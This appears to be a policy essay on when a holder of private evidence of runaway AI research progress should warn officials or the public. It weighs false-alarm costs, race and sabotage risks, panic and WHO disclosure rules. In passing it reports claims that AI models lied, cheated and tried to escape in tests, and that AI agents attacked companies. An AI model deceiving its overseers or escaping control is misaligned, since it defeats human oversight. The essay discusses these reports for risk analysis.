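Data from several companies would help a holder rule out some of these common causes. If research accelerated most at the companies that had automated most of it, after allowing for their chips and staff, AI would be the likely reason. If all of them sped up equally, a new method they had all adopted would be a better explanation. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. These would include how companies divide their computing power and how much of their research budget they spend on it.

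Totals alone can mislead, however. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total grew, even if neither company was growing faster than before. Pooled research data could show a false acceleration in the same way. Whoever pools the data therefore needs each company's figures, defined the same way. An outside body would also have to check them, since Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention.

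More observation would not settle the value of *r* or the importance of computing power, because labour, chips and software have all been growing at once. Experiments could separate their effects. A company could give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and AI labour, and see which shortage slowed them more. It could also check how often ideas that succeed in small experiments still work in its largest models. If they usually do, the compute bottleneck is weaker than sceptics think. The restrictions OpenAI placed on its Astra model in August might have served as a rough experiment of this kind, but its researchers moved most of the computing power to other models within a week.

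The most direct evidence of an explosion would be a pace of progress that kept rising while the supply of chips and researchers stayed the same. Training runs can take three months or more, so a holder might get one good measurement a quarter and need nine months to see three successive rises. In the calculation based on *r*, the pace rises from just over twice to ten times its starting level in less than seven months.

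## What false alarms and missed warnings cost

A holder who thinks there is a 30% chance that runaway progress has begun, as in the calculation above, can make two mistakes. She can raise a false alarm by warning when it hasn't begun, or miss a warning by keeping quiet when it has. Weather forecasters face the same choice all the time and have a simple rule for weighing the two mistakes.

### The cost-loss rule

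The rule compares the cost of a warning, C, with the loss it would avert, L. If the probability of danger is p, silence leads to an average loss of p × L, while a warning costs C whether or not the danger is real. Warning therefore has the lower average cost when p is greater than C/L.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10, answering his cry costs $60. A wolf might kill three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms might then be false.

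Suppose a warning would prevent 20 units of harm if runaway progress has begun. Telling officials privately does 1 unit of harm, mostly by taking up staff time and straining the holder's relationship with the developer. Telling the public does 10, because it may frighten people, disrupt businesses and end the holder's access to the data. A private warning is therefore justified when the probability that runaway progress has begun is above 1/20, or 5%, and a public one when it is above 10/20, or 50%. At 30%, the holder should tell officials but not yet the public.

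These numbers are illustrative, and changing them can change the answer. If a public warning would avert 40 units, its threshold falls to 25% and the holder should go public. She also has to count only the loss that her warning would avert, which may be a small part of the possible damage. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a warning has a 2% chance of preventing it, the avertable loss is 20. If she put the full 1,000 into the formula, she would go public at a probability of 1%, and so would have to raise the alarm over almost any odd result.

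The holder should credit a second warning only with the harm it would avert beyond the first. If officials are already sure to avert half of the 20 units of harm, going public can avert at most the other 10, so it would never be worthwhile if it also causes 10 units of harm. If officials are doing nothing, going public could avert up to 20.

### What the rule leaves out

A false alarm may make people less likely to act on the next warning. Suppose a later warning would save 6 units on average, and a false alarm now would halve the chance that officials act on it. The false alarm would then lose 3 of those units on average. The private warning has a 70% chance of being false, so this adds 2.1 units to its expected harm. The total is 3.1 units, still well below the 6 units the private warning is expected to save.

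Lost credibility matters more to someone who warns often. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who respond to warnings equals the forecaster's threshold for warning, so 20% respond if the forecaster warns at a probability of 20%. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and responding costs almost nothing, the ordinary rule would be to warn of even the slightest risk. But the best threshold in this model is about 58%, because a lower one would persuade too few people and a higher one would produce too few warnings. Roulston and Smith admit that nobody knows how compliance really depends on false alarms. They also find that when strong forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of mistakes, raising the threshold reduces average costs by less than 5%.

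The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for more data. Suppose the holder could watch for three months for a second indicator, independent of the first and just as accurate. It has a 31% chance of appearing, and if it did, her estimate would rise to about 77%. Going public at once would lose 4 units on average, while going public only if the second indicator appears would gain 1.7. But the danger may grow while she waits. To break even, the plan needs at least about 13 of the 20 units to still be avertable after three months, which might not be the case in an intelligence explosion.

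Companies and reputations can recover from a false alarm, but a permanent loss of control over AI would leave nobody able to learn from the mistake. A public warning is also hard to undo, which is another reason for a holder to tell officials first and keep the option of going public later.

The rule adds up the harm to everyone, but the holder has a personal reason to stay quiet even when the total favours a warning. A false alarm could end her career, while a missed warning would mostly hurt strangers who might never learn that she could have told them.

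### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Much of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for other influences on casualties. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. This is the most worrying result in the field because it measures deaths, but it does not show directly that people died because they ignored a warning.

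Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's rate of false warnings did not predict whether residents said they had taken shelter or other precautions. They surveyed 4,162 residents of twelve southeastern states in 2016 and matched the answers to five years of local warning records. On average, about 87% of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false, but respondents guessed a figure below 40%, and their guesses were unrelated to the actual rate. People mostly reported relief and gratitude after a false alarm. About 58% said it would make them more likely to listen next time, though 38% said they would second-guess the next warning.

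Surveys like these rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour. About 30% of the respondents also lived in counties where every warning had been false, so there were few places with accurate warnings to compare them with. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier national survey of 804 people that did find less protective action in counties with more false alarms. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought their warning system made many errors trusted the weather service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would respond to a hypothetical warning. Those errors included tornadoes that arrived without a warning, so failing to warn can also damage credibility.

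Trying to avoid false alarms can lead to more missed warnings. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the weather service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, and forecasters paid more attention to false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the false-alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70% by 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75% to 58%. Some of the missed storms were of little concern, but forecasters still missed many more tornadoes in exchange for a small reduction in false alarms.

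Laboratory experiments can vary the false-alarm rate while holding everything else constant. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had 354 students decide on 60 simulated winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the cost-loss threshold was a 20% chance of freezing. A computer advised them when to salt, and between 53% and 68% of its recommendations were false alarms, depending on the group. Decisions were worse at both the highest and lowest false-alarm rates. Lowering the rate from 64% to 60% did not significantly change how closely people followed the advice.

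Telling the students the probability of frost helped more. Among those whose advice used the correct 20% threshold, seeing the probability reduced the average expected cost of a night from about $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for anyone who followed the advice perfectly. But in an earlier experiment with the same task, students who saw probabilities were less likely than others to salt the roads when the chance of frost was only just high enough to justify it. Similarly, if a holder announces a 30% chance of runaway progress, some officials may focus on the 70% chance that it won't happen and do nothing.

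### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. The virus had infected about 230 soldiers at the base. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. No outbreak had appeared anywhere else when vaccination began in October, and no pandemic followed. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government suspended the program because the shots seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis, in roughly one extra person per 100,000 vaccinated.

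Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the start and for not planning to reconsider. The government could have made the vaccine that spring and stored it until a second outbreak appeared. Making the vaccine, like giving the private warning in the example above, was a fairly modest step that a small risk could justify, but injecting a whole country needed stronger evidence. David Sencer, the health official who had recommended the programme, lost his job over it, but thirty years later he still argued that it is better to overreact than to do too little when lives are at stake.

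### L'Aquila, 2009

Italian officials made the opposite mistake at L'Aquila, where small tremors had worried residents for months and a local technician was issuing his own earthquake predictions. On 31 March 2009 a government commission of experts met in the town. Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television reporter that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax over a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives testified that, because of the reassurance, some victims had stayed indoors instead of sleeping outside, as local families traditionally did after tremors.

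In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in 2015. The prosecution's case concerned the careless assessment of the risk and the false comfort that followed, although many people abroad thought the scientists were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

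Most swarms of tremors end without a large earthquake, so an evacuation order would probably have been a false alarm. Officials could instead have said the risk was small but higher than usual, and let families decide where to sleep. They were so keen to correct one man's alarm that they claimed more certainty than the evidence supported. A holder who doubts a rumour about runaway progress could easily overstate their certainty in the same way.

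### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 is a well-known example of a supposed false alarm in AI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, which could write fairly convincing text, but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". VentureBeat reported that some critics called it fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the caution but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

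OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November. Meanwhile, according to CSET, several outside researchers reproduced all or part of the work. When the full model came out, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although one of its partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

That does not prove the warning was unreasonable, since OpenAI had warned of a possibility and the precaution was small. It delayed the release by nine months, and the company could change its mind at each stage. But the episode gave sceptics an example to cite. In June 2026, two months after declining to release Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale. Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* described the whole sequence as a routine that OpenAI had already performed in 2019.

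Banks and regulators took the Mythos warning seriously anyway. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that German banks were consulting the authorities within days and that the Bank of England had stepped up its testing of AI risks, even though many cybersecurity professors thought the model was roughly what they had expected. Anthropic's evidence was much better than OpenAI's had been. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* notes that in one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks and its predecessor only two. Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested the model itself, and facts that others could check evidently mattered more than one earlier disappointment.

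### Warnings that nobody acts on

Some people worry less about false alarms than about true ones being ignored. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that AI models had already lied, cheated and tried to escape in tests, and that humanity responded with "a collective shrug". According to the supplement, each sign first appeared in a form mild enough to explain away, and by the time a worse one appeared, the subject no longer seemed new. The supplement also points out that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research even after Covid, although a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic.

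Events in 2026 weaken this argument a little, since attacks by AI agents on real companies helped to bring serious bills before Congress.

Expecting people to ignore a warning is a weaker reason to stay silent than it seems. In Roulston and Smith's model, people who ignore a warning avoid no loss but also spend nothing on responding. If only a quarter of people respond, the total expense and the losses avoided both fall by three quarters, so the threshold for warning stays the same. The exception is any harm the holder suffers regardless of how many people respond, such as a lawsuit or lost access.

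### How to warn without losing credibility

A holder can protect her credibility by stating a probability. As Roulston and Smith point out, a forecaster who only says "take shelter" has implicitly decided how much the listener stands to lose and how many false alarms he will tolerate. Given a probability, a minister whose precautions are cheap can act at 10%, while a colleague whose precautions are expensive can wait for 50%.

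Listeners may still treat any warning that comes to nothing as a mistake. On her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, the AI researcher Katja Grace complains that people who see real risks from AI are afraid to mention them, because others assume that the first warning must be about an undeniable danger. She would rather keep detailed records of people's predictions and score them. If a forecaster has issued a hundred warnings at 30%, about thirty of them should have come true. This works well for tornadoes, but a holder might issue only two warnings in a lifetime, which is too few to score reliably.

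A holder who raises a false alarm can explain it afterwards. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre, concludes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, although repeated false alarms are harder to excuse. The holder could prepare for this in the warning itself: "We think there is about a 30% chance that runaway progress has begun. If research stops getting faster over the next two quarters, we will say so and lower our estimate." But confidentiality could prevent her from publishing that correction unless the developer gave permission or her contract already allowed it.

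### A danger that has never happened

The holder's 30% depends on her initial guess of 5% and on assumptions about how often her indicator misleads. She can't test either against earlier cases because nobody has ever seen an intelligence explosion, whereas tornado forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past storms and find out within hours whether a warning was right. She should publish the guess and the assumptions with the figure, so that officials who disagree can put in their own.

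It may also be impossible to tell afterwards whether a warning was a false alarm. If a developer slows its research after a warning and nothing terrible happens, the warning may have prevented a disaster or interrupted harmless progress. Sceptics will count it as a false alarm, and the holder will have no way to prove them wrong.

The tornado studies also concern a different audience, households deciding whether to take shelter. A holder would first approach a few officials who can question her and ask for the data, and they may forgive an honest mistake more readily than the public would. But tornado forecasters have a record of correct warnings, and a holder whose first warning proved false would have none to offset it.

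## Whether a warning sets off a race or a panic

Even a true warning can do harm. If a holder announces that one developer's research is accelerating, rivals may cut back on safety to catch up, a hostile government may try to sabotage the leader, and the public may panic. The 10 units of harm assigned to a public warning in the cost-loss example was a guess, and these fears are the main reasons to think the true figure could be higher. Research provides some support for the fear of a race but very little for the fear of mass panic.

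### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. What a losing team gets from a rival's success depends on the "enmity" between them. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

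Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If each team knows only its own capability, it does best to set its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75 and beats a team with a capability of 1.3, which chooses 0.65. The risk of disaster is then 25%.

If the teams can now see each other's capabilities, the weaker team would rather gamble than lose, so it drops all its precautions and scores 1.3. The stronger team has to cut its safety to about 0.2 to stay ahead, and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. But if the weaker team's capability were only 0.3, the stronger team could take every precaution and still win, so openness would cut the risk from 25% to zero.

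Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's. If neither team knows even its own capability, the risk in this example is zero, because cutting corners would ruin a likely win about as often as it would gain an extra one.

Openness can help when the teams are less hostile. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, so that skill matters less than corner-cutting, the risk is 67% when everything is public and 78% when each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams would need to agree to slow down.

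### When openness makes a race safer

In that model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the weaker one can still win. A state that leads by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20.

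In the main illustration, which assumes high enmity, making capabilities public lowers the risk of disaster when m is below 6 and raises it when m is above 6. Openness always has two effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close together cut corners. When luck plays a large part, a state gains little by cutting corners, so the calming effect is stronger.

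Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive near the end than early on, when nobody knows which approach will work. This is a problem for a holder of acceleration evidence, because the evidence would be strongest when an intelligence explosion was close or already under way, which is also when leaders would be most likely to think that a small lead could decide the outcome.

Both effects have historical examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. America built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. An accurate count would have shown there was no gap to close. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite publicly proved that the Soviet Union had a real but narrow lead, and it set off the space race.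 South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret without prompting its rivals to build their own. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, so they don't test it independently.

A very large lead may not be calming either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, analyses when a lagging state will use a technology before making it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the paper found that a wider gap makes a race between mild rivals safer but a race between bitter rivals more dangerous.

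The models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu also leave out the main message of a warning, which is that the danger is greater or closer than people thought. Their players already know how dangerous the technology is and learn only who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states choose at least as much safety, and often more, when a disaster would harm them more. A warning that made losing control of AI look worse than losing the race could therefore slow the race down, especially if it did not also reveal to the runners-up how close they were.

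### How rivals have reacted so far

Developers respond to news about competitors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that had cost considerably less than leading American models, and published much of its method. Within days Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. But he was responding to a product launch, which showed that a competitor had nearly caught up and did not suggest that anything was out of control.

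Companies have reacted differently to news of danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reportedly paused their code-breaking research after telling the NSA what they had found, and the leaders of rival companies publicly backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. But backing a slowdown is easy, and no published figures show that any of these companies slowed its AI research. It is also unclear whether competitors sped up after METR's November report on Anthropic, since companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power.

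Some of the best evidence on how governments would react comes from exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an American president. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have reached it already and asked for the government's support. Participants often wanted more investment and looser energy regulation. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, even ones that bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

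The participants all had the same news, so much of the difference in how they reacted came from their prior beliefs. A holder can't control those beliefs, but she can avoid reinforcing the idea that the winner takes everything.

### Could a warning provoke an attack?

A government that thought it was losing the race might attack the leader instead of trying to catch up. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They expected it to threaten to sabotage the rival's project, perhaps by secretly corrupting training runs at first and, in the extreme, by destroying data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea and argues that the threat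 of sabotage could become a system of deterrence with the right stabilising measures.

If they are right, a holder who announced runaway AI progress at an American company could give China a reason to strike. Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that AI development has no equivalent. China might treat a respected evaluator's public warning as the missing red line, even if the evaluator put the chance of runaway progress at only 30%.

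AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a mistake could escalate. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was surging ahead, and trigger a sabotage plan. Each government might also strike early because it expected the other to do so. But this danger exists even if a holder stays silent, since governments are already spying on each other's AI projects and guessing from partial evidence. A careful warning could make governments less afraid if it showed that progress was slower than they had assumed.

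Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the probability of a war over AI is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting a monopoly. A holder should therefore worry about how her own government would use the news, as well as how its enemies would.

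Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that leaders' beliefs about AI affect stability more than AI's actual rate of progress. If so, even a mistaken warning could be dangerous. But Mueller also thinks China might be happy to let America reach AGI first and then copy the results, in which case it would rather spy on American laboratories than wreck them. He expects America's armed forces to do much to deter a large attack, but thinks small, deniable sabotage would be harder to deter. If a warning did provoke China, theft and covert interference with computers therefore seem more likely than missile strikes. Developers could prepare by tightening their security before the warning became public, which is a good reason to tell them and the security services first.

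### Exchanging warnings between states

States could make an alarming announcement less dangerous by agreeing beforehand how to share such news. Chan and colleagues propose that countries exchange reports of AI incidents, agree on norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion, and run war games to practise their response. A government that had received such reports every month could compare an alarming one with earlier ones and would know whom to call about it.

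Contributors to the RAND volume disagree about how much openness would achieve. Sarah Kreps thinks that uncertainty about rivals is the main source of instability, so a faster but more transparent race could be safer than a slow and secretive one. Miles Brundage replies that competition itself makes companies and countries cut corners. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors who checked one would see secrets about the other. Governments would therefore be reluctant to let them in.

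Governments could also give rivals something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the trailing country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact might be more attractive if both sides thought they could lose control of AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding such shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose instead making a country's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival would gain less by attacking.

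A holder cannot arrange any of this alone, and her government's promises may not reassure anyone. Mueller's rule of thumb is that when words and actions conflict, rivals believe the actions. China would give little weight to an American statement that everything was under control if American companies were moving more of their chips into automated research.

### Do people panic?

The engineers at the Citicorp Center kept quiet partly because they feared that the public would panic. Sociologists who study disasters have found that this seldom happens. In a 1954 article, the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli described panic as flight in which frightened people lose self-control and disregard their ties to others. He wrote that it tended to occur only when people thought they were about to be trapped, felt powerless and believed that nobody would help them. In most disasters, people look for their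 families and help strangers, and officials have more trouble persuading people to leave than preventing a stampede.

People can still overreact in an orderly way. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Well over 100,000 people left, many from much further away. Officials had given confused and conflicting accounts of the danger, so leaving was a reasonable precaution for a family that didn't know whom to believe.

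*Elites and Panic*, a 2008 article by Lee Clarke and Caron Chess, argues that people in power fear public panic, sometimes cause it, and sometimes panic themselves. Their panic can do more damage than the public's because they control more resources. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for instance, the mayor of New Orleans took police officers off search and rescue to deal with looters while lurid and often false stories of violence were spreading.

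With acceleration evidence, then, panic among officials might be more dangerous than panic among the public, because a frightened president could order a crash programme or an act of sabotage, while most citizens could do little worse than stockpile food. This weakens the argument for telling only governments, though there are still reasons to tell them first. It also suggests giving officials some options other than racing along with the warning.

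Investors and bank depositors are exceptions to the usual finding because they can have good reason to sell or withdraw their money before others do. A week after DeepSeek released R1, investors began to doubt that AI companies would need so many expensive chips, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

News of an intelligence explosion could move prices at least as much, in hard-to-predict directions. A holder could limit the damage by warning financial regulators shortly beforehand and publishing while markets are closed. Because markets can recover, the risk of a fall in share prices is a poor reason to withhold a warning, though it is a reason to time one carefully.

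### What a warning can leave out

Rankings and the size of a lead are the details most likely to make rivals race. The runner-up learns from them that it is losing and, if the gap is small, that it might still win by cutting corners. A predicted finishing date could be almost as bad, because it makes the race look nearly decided. Details of training methods help rivals go faster whether or not the news alarms them. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a company suddenly moving computing power to internal research could also provoke a race.

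A holder can leave all of these out of a public warning and still say that research is accelerating, how sure they are, and what could go wrong. Chan and colleagues' paper came close to this in September 2026. Its message, as Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, was that a year's worth of progress could happen in weeks. Senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft co-wrote the paper, which did not indicate which company was ahead. But it relied mostly on public evidence about the whole industry. A holder would be adding private evidence, possibly from one company, and would find it harder to keep that company's position out of the warning.

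Publishing even a bare figure for the pace of research reveals information to competitors. If an evaluator known to be working at one company announces that research there has doubled in speed, every competitor can compare that with its own records. A holder with data from several companies could publish a range covering all of them, or say only that at least one had passed a stated speed. An evaluator that sees only one company could describe the change publicly in words and give the number only to governments.

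Officials would need the name of the company and the size of its lead to decide what to do, and they might leak both. The holder could make officials less tempted to race by including evidence of the danger in the same briefing, such as safety checks that the company no longer has time to finish.

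## Whether disclosure dries up reporting: the World Health Organization

A warning could make the holder lose its source of data, even if it sets off neither a race nor a panic. Developers mostly choose what evaluators see, and they might show less if they expected it to become public, much as some patients seem to have confided less in therapists who had a duty to warn. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, has had a similar problem for decades. It relies on governments to report disease outbreaks, although news of an outbreak can greatly reduce a country's trade and tourism. The evidence suggests that governments withhold reports mainly when reporting brings punishment and they think they can hide the outbreak.

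### How an outbreak report travels

The rules are in the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, trace them to nineteenth-century European agreements on keeping out cholera. From 1981 the Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, governments often failed to report even these diseases and routinely imposed excessive restrictions on trade and travel. In 2005, after the SARS epidemic, governments rewrote the Regulations to cover any threat to health.

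Suppose doctors notice a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event, according to the Independent Panel's pandemic review, *COVID-19* (2021). They consider whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it might lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

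The WHO may also hear of the outbreak from someone else, such as a journalist or a laboratory. It must then ask the government to verify the story, and the government has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. Under the current text of the Regulations, in the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), if the government refuses the WHO's help and the risk is large enough, the WHO should tell other governments what it knows.

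The WHO sends other governments, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a health risk. But it generally may not pass on what a government has reported about its own outbreak until it has declared an emergency or confirmed that the disease has spread internationally, or until there is evidence that the country cannot contain the disease or that other countries need to take control measures at once. The WHO must consult the government before sharing the information, but doesn't need its consent.

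The rule on telling the public is stricter. After sharing a government's report with other governments, the WHO may publish it only if other information about the outbreak is already public and people need an authoritative account.

The WHO's strongest warning is to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that endangers other countries and may need a coordinated response. Its Director-General consults the affected government and a committee of outside experts, then decides. The government can argue against a declaration but cannot veto it.

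Most reports never get that far. By December 2011 the United States had 24 events on the WHO's secure website, including flu cases, botulism and an oil spill, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*.

### From SARS to Ebola

SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002, and the WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003. China had at first feared that disclosure would harm its economy and foreign trade, and it was right to expect losses. Chinese hotels lost 80% of their guests, and the epidemic cost the world economy about $40 billion, according to estimates in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Nobody can say how much of this came from the disclosure and how much from the disease, which would eventually have frightened travellers even without it.

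The WHO declared its first emergency under the new rules on 25 April 2009, over H1N1 swine flu. The virus turned out to be milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of causing needless alarm. Five years later it acted too late, when the Ebola outbreak in West Africa became public in March 2014 and the WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* reports that later reviews were unanimously critical and suggested that better preparation and a faster response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths.

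### Public praise and private frustration, January 2020

On 30 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan alerted the city's hospitals to a pneumonia of unknown cause. The WHO heard about it the next day from three sources, none of which was a notification from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed after seeing media reports, the outbreak-tracking website ProMED posted an alert, and the WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan. The WHO formally requested verification on 3 January, received initial information on 44 cases that day, and alerted all governments on 5 January.

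Getting the details was much harder. A Chinese government laboratory had decoded the virus's genome by 2 January, but the national health commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Commission officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and make sure the results were consistent. The Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press investigation, reports that a Shanghai laboratory led by Zhang Yongzhen published the genome on 11 January. Government laboratories hurried to release theirs the next day. China then took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed data on patients.

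Throughout January the WHO publicly praised China's openness. In private, its senior official in China, Gauden Galea, complained that "they're giving it to us 15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. The Associated Press, which had obtained recordings of the WHO's meetings, thought the praise was most likely an attempt to coax more information out of China. On 22 and 23 January the expert committee split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The WHO declared one on 30 January, when the outbreak was at least 100 times larger than on 2 January.

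Flattery may have helped the WHO get a small team into Wuhan on 20 January, but Zhang's decision to publish, not flattery, made the genome available sooner. The praise also misled other governments about how much the WHO had been told. An evaluator who publicly thanked a developer for its cooperation while privately struggling to get data would make the same mistake.

### The power to publish without consent

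In May 2021 the Independent Panel proposed that the WHO should be free to publish information about any outbreak with pandemic potential immediately, without the government's approval, and that its investigators should have access to outbreak sites at short notice. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* quotes the panel's co-chair Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, as saying that sensitivities about sovereignty should not delay a warning to the world. The Independent reports that Sophie Harman, a professor of international politics, told the Associated Press that governments were unlikely to agree.

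Harman was right. The amendments governments adopted on 1 June 2024 took effect in most countries in September 2025 and left the confidentiality rules almost unchanged. They changed "may" to "should" in two places, so governments should now consult the WHO about events too uncertain to require notification, and the WHO should share what it knows when a government refuses its help in a serious case. Phelan and Gostin regret that the amendments did not clarify the rules on travel restrictions, which can delay outbreak reporting.

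Since governments never gave the WHO the power the panel wanted, nobody knows whether they would have reported less if it had it.

### Ebola again, 2026

On 15 May 2026 a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed that a rare species of Ebola virus was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The government announced the outbreak the same day, and Uganda had confirmed two imported cases by the next day. On 17 May Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's Director-General, declared an emergency after consulting both governments but before convening the expert committee. He was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee, according to the WHO (2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

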